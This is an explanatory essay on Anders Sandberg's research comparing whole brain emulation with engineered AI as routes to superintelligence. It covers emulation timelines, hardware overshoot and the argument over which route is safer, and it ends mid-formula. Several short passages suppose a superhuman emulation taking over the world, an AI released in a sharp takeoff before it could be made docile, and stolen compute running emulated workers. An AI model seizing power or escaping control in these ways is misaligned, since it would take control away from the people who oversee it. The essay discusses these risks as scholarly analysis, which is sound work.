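# Anders Sandberg on brain emulation and engineered AI as routes to superintelligence

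## The two routes and Sandberg's work on them

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one from a human brain. Such an emulation would be a machine with human-level intelligence that no programmer had designed, and its owners could copy it or run it faster than the original. People who study superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field) therefore see emulation as one possible route to it. The other main route is de novo AI, which engineers build and train without copying any particular brain, and which includes today's large AI models.

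Anders Sandberg has written about both routes. He earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Stockholm University and worked from 2006 to 2024 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded. He then moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a two-day workshop on emulation for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom worked the participants' suggestions into a technical report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The workshop deliberately left ethics, personal identity and social consequences for later. The field has stayed small, but in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) credits the roadmap with starting a research community that now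 tries to turn brain scans into working models.

### From a brain to a running model

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from simulation, which has only some of the original's properties. An emulation has all the relevant ones, including the original's internal chain of causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) makes much the same distinction.

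The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it gives outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

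Under a strict standard, probably no brain could be emulated. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that started in very slightly different states would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original brain might have, but not necessarily exactly as the original did.

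Making an emulation starts with preserving the brain. The roadmap assumes a method that destroys the brain, because scanning a living one at the necessary resolution looks much harder. Technicians would remove the brain, fix it chemically so that its fine structure survives, perhaps stain it, and cut it into blocks small enough for a microscope. Every cut severs nerve fibres, and someone has to match the ends on both sides. Laboratories already fix and slice tissue, but they work with far smaller volumes and can tolerate more damage.

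The next step is scanning. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres across or less. The workshop's consensus was that a scan would have to resolve boxes of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain of about 1.3 litres holds roughly 10²¹ of them. In 2008 only electron microscopy seemed able to resolve the connections between neurons, and it reveals little about their chemistry. It is therefore unclear whether a picture of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, is enough to tell what that synapse does. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing this by imaging a piece of nervous system whose function is already known and seeing whether researchers can recover the function from the images.

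Scan interpretation turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, fill gaps and trace each cell through the stack of slices. It must then identify the cell types and synapses, work out what connects to what, and estimate the numbers that govern each part's behaviour. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online analysis, reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors in one map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. The analysis also predicts that AI will remove most of that work, which seems reasonable, since machines can learn to trace cells through images.

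Interpretation also requires the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time, which no scan of a single brain can supply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training sets. Weights do nothing without a program that uses them. For example, biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons in the nematode worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the cells, which are small and hard to probe.

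Finally, running the model takes memory to hold the brain's state, processors to update it and fast links between the processors, since neurons all work at once. The model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, and surroundings for the body to act in. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) count providing the body and surroundings among four essential technologies, alongside scanning, translating the scan and running the model. It is probably the easiest of the four. In *Everything and More*, a philosopher's critique of the whole project, Mandelbaum (2022) grants that anyone who could copy a brain's function could easily add senses, limbs and objects to handle.

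The roadmap describes emulating a worm first, then an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal, and finally a human. Researchers could test the emulations along the way by training an animal before scanning it and checking whether its emulation still performs the trained response.

### How much detail is enough

A brain contains far too many molecules to track individually, so emulation is practical only if most of that detail can be left out. The argument therefore depends on scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail below which a finer simulation would be no more faithful to the brain.

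A computer has such a level, because one can reproduce its logic without modelling the currents in its circuits. So does a laser, whose overall behaviour can be predicted without following each atom. Fluid turbulence does not, because predicting the large-scale flow requires the small-scale flow as well. For the brain, there is some cause for worry, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. But a computer is also sensitive to single bits without being sensitive to single electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open question for experiment whether the brain has a level below which disturbances do not affect the levels above. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

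They sort the possible levels into a hierarchy that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the level above it and adds more.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections typical of the species |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
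| 4 | Networks of simple neurons that fire, with synapses that change |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes and the inner geometry of cells |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

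Models further down the table require less understanding of how the mind works but more computing power. A model at level 1 would need little computing power, but only someone who understood the mind could write it. A model at level 10 would require little knowledge beyond basic mechanics, but an absurd amount of computing power.

An informal poll at the workshop put the likely answer at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, though later ones could mostly do without them. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum that could capture what is specific to one individual, and that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute. These opinions are weak evidence, because the attendees were a small invited group, and people who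 spend two days planning brain emulation are more likely than most neuroscientists to think it can be done. The poll did give the roadmap a definite range of levels whose requirements it could estimate.

It also weakens a common criticism. Mandelbaum assumes that hopes for emulation rest on the connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain's neurons, and objects that the wiring may not determine everything that matters to a mind. He may well be right, but levels 5 and 6 already include ion channels and neurotransmitters, so most of the workshop had accepted this point fifteen years earlier. His argument is stronger as one about practical difficulty, because each extra layer of detail means more to scan, understand and compute. If the brain's separating level turned out to be at the scale of single molecules, emulation might be possible in principle but never happen.

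### What has to be true

Sandberg's sole-authored chapter *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) presents emulation as a way to get software intelligence by copying biological intelligence, without necessarily understanding it. In a passage that Mandelbaum quotes, Sandberg says the approach is characterized by "nonorganicism", the assumption that one must understand the brain's components and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole.

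He and Bostrom had listed the other assumptions in 2008. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must have no effect on behaviour. Scale separation must hold. Scientists must be able to understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the result. The brain and some parts of the body must be enough. The project also fails if scans cannot capture the information that matters, and the roadmap lists whether they can as one of its main uncertainties.

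Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several grades of success in brain emulation, from a bare inventory of parts, through an emulation that behaves like a generic human, to one recognisable as a particular person. They set aside whether such an emulation would have experiences or would be that person, though they say that a conscious emulation requires mental states to be possible in more than one kind of material. The grade that matters for superintelligence, an emulation that could do a human job, does not depend on that assumption.

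The most fundamental objection to computability concerns analogue signals. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, points out that much in the brain varies continuously. The interval between two nerve impulses can take any value, and so can the strength of a connection. A digital computer works in steps, so it always misses the values between them.

Sandberg and Bostrom answer with what they call the argument from noise. Every physical device is subject to noise, so a brain cannot reliably use differences smaller than its own noise. Once the computer's steps are finer than that noise, the errors they introduce are no larger than those the brain already makes.

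Shores replies that the noise itself may be useful. He cites research in which analogue noise helped neural networks learn, and other work suggesting that the brain's noise is "wild", meaning that extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and that each event influences later ones. A computer's random numbers might not reproduce this kind of noise. Even if they did, the copy and the original would soon diverge.

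I think most engineers would say that the reply based on noise still holds, or at least that nothing in the rejoinder requires the noise to come from an analogue source.

A program can add noise, including noise with heavy tails and long-lasting correlations. An emulation can also diverge from the original without failing, since the softer standard requires only behaviour the original could have shown. Shores does cast doubt on whether a copy that diverges is still the same person. That matters a great deal to anyone hoping to survive as software, but has much less bearing on whether the software would be intelligent.

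### Copying, designing and borrowing

Emulation needs data about one brain and rules for how its parts behave, but not a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom cite rhythmic firing across groups of neurons, which may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If so, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its makers didn't know its purpose. They add that in practice the makers still need some understanding of function to know which data to collect and whether the result works.

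De novo AI does not copy a brain, so it needs a design that works or a training method that finds one. This looked like a serious handicap in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas there was no clear measure of how far AI was from success. The success of training has since weakened the contrast. Engineers choose a large model's architecture, data and objective, and training determines the rest, so they, like the builders of an emulation, can end up with a capable system whose inner workings they do not understand. The remaining difference is that an emulation inherits its structure from a human being, along with that person's memories and motives, while a trained model acquires its structure from data and a training objective.

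The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the 2007 workshop, argues in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that the relative difficulty of emulation and ordinary AI depends mainly on whether brain cells are simpler to model than whole brains. Simple cells would also reduce the other obstacles to emulation, because there would be less detail to scan and the model could run on smaller computers. This argument is useful for judging the difficulty of emulation, but the comparison depends on the assumption that ordinary AI must match the brain's complexity, and an AI with a very different design might not have to.

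Neuromorphic AI lies between the two routes. It borrows principles from the brain without copying any one person's brain, and it could draw on unfinished emulation research. A good model of how a patch of cortex learns, for example, might improve an AI system long before anyone could scan a whole brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed such spin-offs among the benefits of emulation research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts them as the main danger, arguing that AI developers would take up any partial insight powerful enough to be useful.

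That disagreement is as much about the order in which the technologies arrive as about the technologies themselves. If emulation arrives after superintelligent de novo AI, it can do little to make the transition to superintelligence safer, and research towards emulation might hasten the AI it was meant to precede. Sandberg addressed the timing in a 2014 forecast and some of the dangers in a paper with Peter Eckersley. Bostrom compared the routes in *Superintelligence*, and Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which emulation comes first. Their arguments concern which route will reach human-level intelligence first and which would be safer.

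## Which route comes first

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated dates for only one part of emulation, the computer. They asked when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain if prices kept falling as they had. Their estimates were 2019 for a model made of simple firing neurons, 2033 for one that includes ion channels and voltages, and 2044 for one that also tracks neurotransmitters and metabolism. Scanning and interpretation might take longer, so emulation on that budget could come later than these dates but not earlier.

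### Sandberg's 2014 forecast

Sandberg (2014) added the missing parts in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times.

Each run starts with the level of detail an emulation needs, which Sandberg draws from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level. The level determines how many parts the computer must simulate and how much work each one takes, which together give a computing requirement, C. He then draws a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

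For each run, Sandberg fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on the price of computing. The curve, M(t), gives the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. All the curves eventually level off, because physics limits how fast a computer can work. The hardware is ready in the year when M(t) × B reaches C.

Sandberg estimates separate dates for scanning and neuroscience. He assumes that serious research begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning then takes ten years, give or take ten, since he regards it as an engineering project comparable to sequencing the human genome. He uses a much wider spread for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody knows how hard it is to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives at the latest of the three dates.

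The numbers in this example run are invented. Emulating the brain requires C = 10¹⁶ MIPS (million instructions per second) and the project has $10 million, so the hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10⁹ MIPS, which happens in 2043 on this run's curve. Research begins in 2024, scanning works by 2037, and neuroscientists can interpret a scan by 2053. Emulation therefore arrives in 2053, ten years after the hardware is ready.

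Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

In 20% of runs, computers never become good enough, so emulation arrives by 2064 in only about 40% of all runs. That figure doesn't include the chance that the other conditions for emulation fail, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate it.

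Which part comes last affects how much warning people would get. If the hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated small animals, and everyone can watch the price of computing fall. If the neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades in which most people had dismissed the field.

### Overshoot

A late breakthrough would also have a larger immediate effect. Sandberg measures that effect by overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware can run when emulation first works. He chose $1 million because that is roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker.

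Suppose that in the invented run, computing power per dollar doubles every year from 2043 to 2053. It grows about a thousandfold, and by 2053 $1 million buys enough for 100 emulations. If the neuroscience had been ready by 2040, emulation would have arrived in 2043, when $1 million bought enough for only a tenth of one. With a large overshoot, the owners could run many copies from the start, or run a few very fast, and the economy could change abruptly.

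When hardware comes last, overshoot always lies between 0.001 and 1, because the project must spend between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. Overshoot varies far more in the other cases. The most tightly clustered half of the runs has an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10¹⁶.

Sandberg doubts that the extreme cases are plausible, with good reason. By 2100 his curves range from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar, even excluding the most extreme tenth. At the top of that range, a computer working at one of the physical limits he cites, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, would have to weigh 300 kilograms for every dollar it cost. The largest overshoots therefore depend on growth beyond what is probably physically possible. A moderate overshoot needs only a decade or two in which computers improve while neuroscientists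 are stuck.

### How far to trust the dates

Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computing data, and with a plain exponential curve that never levels off.

| Curve for computing power | A quarter by | Half by | Three quarters by | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% of runs |
| S-shaped, older data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% of runs |
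| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. With the older data, emulation seems to arrive five years earlier, but it does not arrive at all in half of the runs, so only about a quarter of all runs have it by 2059. The exponential gives much later dates because it follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000.

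The choice of curve therefore moves the median by up to 56 years, about twice the gap between the quartiles of the main forecast. Sandberg acknowledges this kind of weakness, describing the model as "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that it combines his own guesses and calculates what they imply. More runs would not improve the guesses. The model is still useful for seeing which guesses matter, and someone who disagrees with one can change it and see how the forecast changes.

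The forecast also has no date for de novo AI, so it can't show which route comes first.

### The argument about order

Sandberg seems never to have taken a firm position on which route would come first. The roadmap treated emulation as having the clearer goal, but that doesn't mean emulation was closer. In 2023 he gave a talk called "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" at a workshop he co-chaired. The title leaves open whether emulation would help AI along, slowly overtake it or arrive too late to matter. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he was optimistic about what different disciplines could do together and cautious about the difficulties.

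In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected emulation within roughly a century and human-level AI built from scratch well after that. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At a rate of 5 to 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a similar view, that AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Even when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

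This method has some merit because researchers know the unsolved problems in their own subfields, and AI had a long record of predictions whose dates were too early. But it assumes a constant rate of progress, and a larger, similar survey produced much shorter estimates and more reports of acceleration.

The method also looks worse when applied to emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of the 2025 report on the field, gives the largest piece of human brain mapped in full detail as about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. If that were 20 years' progress, mapping the rest at the same rate would take nearly 30 million years. That estimate isn't credible because the cost of mapping is falling fast, but a forecaster who allows for accelerating progress in emulation has to allow for it in AI too.

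The case for de novo AI coming first is that engineers can use any design that works, without scanning a brain or needing a computer that can reproduce one in biological detail. They can also sell an AI system that does only part of a job and use the money to build the next one, whereas half an emulated brain might be worth very little. Jacob Cannell said at the 2023 workshop that an emulation is worth running as a worker only if it costs no more than an AI that can do the same work.

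None of this guaranteed that anyone would find a design. In 2014 it was reasonable to think that finding one might take a long time, but the success of training has changed that.

### The two routes in 2026

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR found it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, so they don't measure the full range of human abilities. Even so, this progress is much faster than Hanson's estimate assumed.

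Emulation has also advanced, but it started much further behind. The full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

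A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a human map would cost a billion dollars if the price fell to about one cent per neuron. Mammal brains are also harder to map, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Sandberg's 2014 model budgets for computers but not for scanning, which now looks like one of its more serious omissions.

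Researchers also need recordings from living brains to supply what a map leaves out. No one has yet recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The methods are usually too slow to catch every impulse. At the 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley reported that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. He took this as evidence that signals outside the synapses also matter, though some of the other pairs presumably influence each other through intermediate neurons.

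Computing power is less of an obstacle than Sandberg expected, at least for simple models. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that also run large AI models. A budget of $1 million would allow $50 per GPU, so the roadmap's date of 2019 was too early. A budget of $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's range in 2014, would allow $50,000 per GPU, which is about what they cost.

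In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The team had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. Simulating neurons in more detail would take much more computing power, so hardware could still be the last part to arrive. For now, computers could run a crude model of a human brain, but the data needed for one is missing.

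### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the team combined brain and body models that other researchers had already published.

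The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and activity spreads through the network. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000.

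The software turns their activity into simple instructions, such as to turn or walk faster. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies' movements, then move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The simulation also includes a model of the fly's visual system, but this has little effect on its behavior. The simulated fly can't learn, and it has no hormones and almost nothing corresponding to hunger or tiredness.

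The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body like this could make almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, look like fly behaviour. The foundation, which promotes research on emulation, wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly.

That objection is right about walking, which comes from the controllers. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the brain model had already reproduced the circuits for both without a body, and its creators had checked the results against real flies. So the wiring seems to carry useful information about some simple reflexes. Reproducing a whole fly would take much more, and Eon Systems accepts that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough.

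Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could exist within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. His range includes Sandberg's median of 2064, but the two reached their dates differently. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't copy any particular person or count as WBE in the strict sense.

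On this evidence, engineered AI will almost certainly reach human level first, unless its development stops for decades or progress on emulation becomes much faster. Hanson's view that emulation would come first was defensible when he formed it but now looks wrong.

### Whether AI could bring emulation sooner

AI might speed up the development of emulation. Even before the latest AI models, experts disagreed widely about how quickly emulation could be developed. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, told the 2023 workshop that a human brain could be uploaded within five years, and that scanning it could cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple, then a researcher at Oxford, presented a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. Sandberg and Dalrymple discussed the plan later that year with the AI safety researcher Lisa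 Thiergart and others in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

The dialogue includes a rough calculation of the cost. The plan uses expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak tissue in a gel that swells, making the tissue's fine structure visible under ordinary light microscopes. A human brain swollen elevenfold in each direction would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, over a thousand times McIntyre's figure for the whole scan.

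X-rays from particle accelerators might do the imaging for about $3 billion, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein, and the proteins in a neuron's membrane control how it responds to signals. One participant thought it about 70% likely that measuring these proteins would be a serious obstacle. The cheaper method might be enough if a cell's shape predicts its proteins, but to find out whether it does, researchers would first have to measure the proteins in samples from every part of the brain. Dalrymple had also said that the emulation resulting from the scan might be unable to form new memories, which would make it much less useful as a researcher.

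AI already helps with part of this work. Google's PATHFINDER, which traces neurons through images, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. The dialogue ranks the remaining tasks by how soon AI could take them over: first modelling the nervous system from the map, then controlling the microscopes better, then designing them, and finally manufacturing, running and repairing an enormous number of them.

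Finding out what a failed model lacks would also be hard to automate. If an emulated piece of tissue behaves differently from the original, the fault might be in the scan, the software or the biological experiment, or the model might be missing a brain process that nobody thought to measure. With enough adjustable parameters, researchers could make a bad model fit the data and never discover the mistake.

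Sandberg proposed catching some of these errors with what he called a "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial network whose computation they already know, convert it into a realistic network of simulated neurons, and produce fake scans of it. They could then check whether their software recovers the original computation. AI could run many such tests because they need no laboratory. The tests would catch mistakes in interpreting a scan, but they couldn't reveal a biological process that the researchers left out of the fake brain.

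Schons accepts that AI will greatly speed up some steps but doubts that it will shorten the whole project as much. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many require people to handle tissue at a pace set by chemistry. His argument is strongest for the next few years, while people still do most of the laboratory work. Much more capable AI could design better methods and run the laboratories, and emulation might then arrive decades before 2064.

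Emulation would still arrive second, because the AI needed for the hardest tasks would have to come first. The dialogue describes that AI as close to a superintelligence that can maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

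## Whether emulation is the safer route

Engineered AI will probably arrive first, but governments and funders could try to change that. Differential technology development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones, is a reason to hurry emulation only if emulation is safer. It may be safer because an emulation begins with a human being's motives, whereas engineers have to give an engineered AI its goals and may fail. But an owner or a thief could copy an emulation thousands of times.

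In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for features that would make emulation catastrophically dangerous and for policies that might help. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the earlier research happens and on whether computer security favors attackers or defenders.

### Arriving while computers are slow

Their main claim is that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Suppose the neuroscience is ready in 2050, when a project's budget buys enough hardware for exactly one emulation. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget will buy 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much by 2070. If the neuroscience were not ready until 2070, the project could start with about 1,000 copies.

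The project that starts in 2050 also reaches 1,000 copies by 2070, but everyone else has had 20 years to watch the number grow from one and to deal with problems while they are small. A delay of d years multiplies the starting number of copies by 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time of computing power. If computing power doubles only every four years, a 20-year delay multiplies the starting number by just 32. Hurrying the neuroscience has no benefit until the hardware is affordable.

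The AI industry has since changed these calculations by buying enormous numbers of chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast in which the world has enough AI chips by the end of 2027 to run about 5,000 emulations, if the chips did nothing else. Each emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, so few people would want to use one for ordinary work. Still, if someone solved the scientific problems, there would already be enough hardware for a sizeable population of emulations, and the supply of hardware will keep growing while those problems remain unsolved.

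Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, doubted that emulation would arrive gradually. Most technologies improve in small steps as designers learn, but emulation copies a finished design from nature, so ability could jump as soon as the copying works. She compared it to picking the lock on another civilisation's store of nanotechnology. This is a good argument for a jump from no emulations to one. But if the first emulation fills a data centre and works at human speed, the jump adds only one very expensive worker, and slow computers would still limit further progress.

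In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that emulation was unusually likely to bring a big jump. He also thought researchers might learn useful principles from the brain before they could copy it. In that case the jump would be smaller, but AI developers would benefit first.

### Scans, theft and openness

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Their reasoning is probably that many people would already have been scanned when the first emulation worked, so no single person's copies would dominate.

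This advice is in some tension with the advice to hurry, and the two are compatible only if the neuroscience follows soon after the scans. If the scans are ready long before the neuroscience, computers will keep improving and the breakthrough may come with a very large overshoot. A large and varied first population is probably safer than a large population of one person's copies, but a small one that grows slowly might be safer than either.

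Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if computers are secure enough for owners to enforce their rights over processing time. If processing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between countries, because a successful attacker could run large numbers of skilled emulated workers on other people's machines. A government that feared this would have a reason to attack first.

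Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether computers can be kept secure. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software because they see some reasons to think that security is achievable. Publishing the methods and software would then make emulation safer, presumably because no single group would have a monopoly, but openness may make things worse if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. At the 2023 workshop, Lisa Thiergart instead stressed keeping technical insights confidential, according to Foresight Institute.

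Engineered AI complicates the security condition because very capable AI will probably exist before anyone builds an emulation. Attackers could use it to break into computers, and hardware worth $40,000 an hour would be an attractive target. Defenders could use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, and they may have decades to do so. If attackers gain the advantage, the paper's conditions imply that emulation would be destabilising and that open publication might be a mistake.

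### Software that arrives late

Sandberg had already applied the argument about hardware to de novo AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses a popular prediction that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon exist and that software to match would follow within about two decades. The prediction about software is the doubtful part. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg pointed out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depended on rare ideas and on experiments that had to be done one after another, so ten thousand researchers working for a year probably couldn't match a thousand working for ten.

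If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They can then add copies only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers are stuck, so they can run many copies at once when they succeed. Sandberg concluded that an intelligence explosion could be early and gradual, or late and sharp, but that a late and gradual one was hard to argue for. He considered a sharp one dangerous because developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to skimp on safety.

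Large AI models only partly fit this picture. Developers train them near the limit of what they can afford. But training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, so the same machines can run many copies as soon as training ends. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the 20,000 GPUs needed for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An emulation doesn't need a huge training run, because the brain it copies has already done the learning. The gradual start that Shulman and Sandberg describe is therefore more plausible for emulation than for the kind of AI that engineers have built.

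In 2010 Sandberg concluded that if AI looked likely to arrive late and suddenly, people could try to bring emulation forward, to a time when hardware would still limit it. He admitted that the neuroscience might get stuck, which would lead to the same surplus of computers. He also thought that emulation might yield insights that set off AI development. In this scenario those insights would probably be welcome, because AI would then arrive while computers were still scarce.

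### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom considers that kind of spillover a serious danger. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expects researchers to produce a crude emulation with "a distorted human-ish mind" before they can copy someone faithfully. He thinks their work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI even earlier, and he dislikes this route because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, summarises the argument in *Superintelligence* that neuromorphic AI would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align with human values, while lacking the compassion that an emulation might inherit.

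The difference between neuromorphic and de novo AI now looks smaller than it did in 2014. Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach that would force programmers to know what they were doing, and he complained that borrowing from the brain would not. Training a large model doesn't force them to know either.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers three supposed advantages of emulation: people would understand its abilities better, it would have human motives, and it would lead to a slower takeoff, meaning a slower passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He doubts all three. We can't tell from experience with ordinary people how a mind would respond to being made much cleverer. An emulation may have to be very accurate to keep a person's values, and even a decent person might behave badly with superhuman abilities and a chance to take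 over the world. He thinks a slower takeoff is possible, because emulation uses computers inefficiently and would leave less spare computing capacity, but not assured.

The worry about accuracy has grown. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person whose emotions and personality have changed after long-term drug use, though they are still recognisably the same. Developers might also find such an emulation harder to inspect than an AI system they had designed to be studied.

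Bostrom's other main objection is that developing emulation first would only postpone the danger from de novo AI. De novo AI isn't limited by the structure of the brain, so it should eventually become more powerful than emulation, and people would still have to survive its arrival. If de novo AI comes first, they face that danger once, and later emulations are unlikely to add much to it.

Some invented numbers show what the objection requires. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the chance of catastrophe when emulation arrives, and b the chance when AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. Emulation first is safer only if

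e + (1 − e)b < a.

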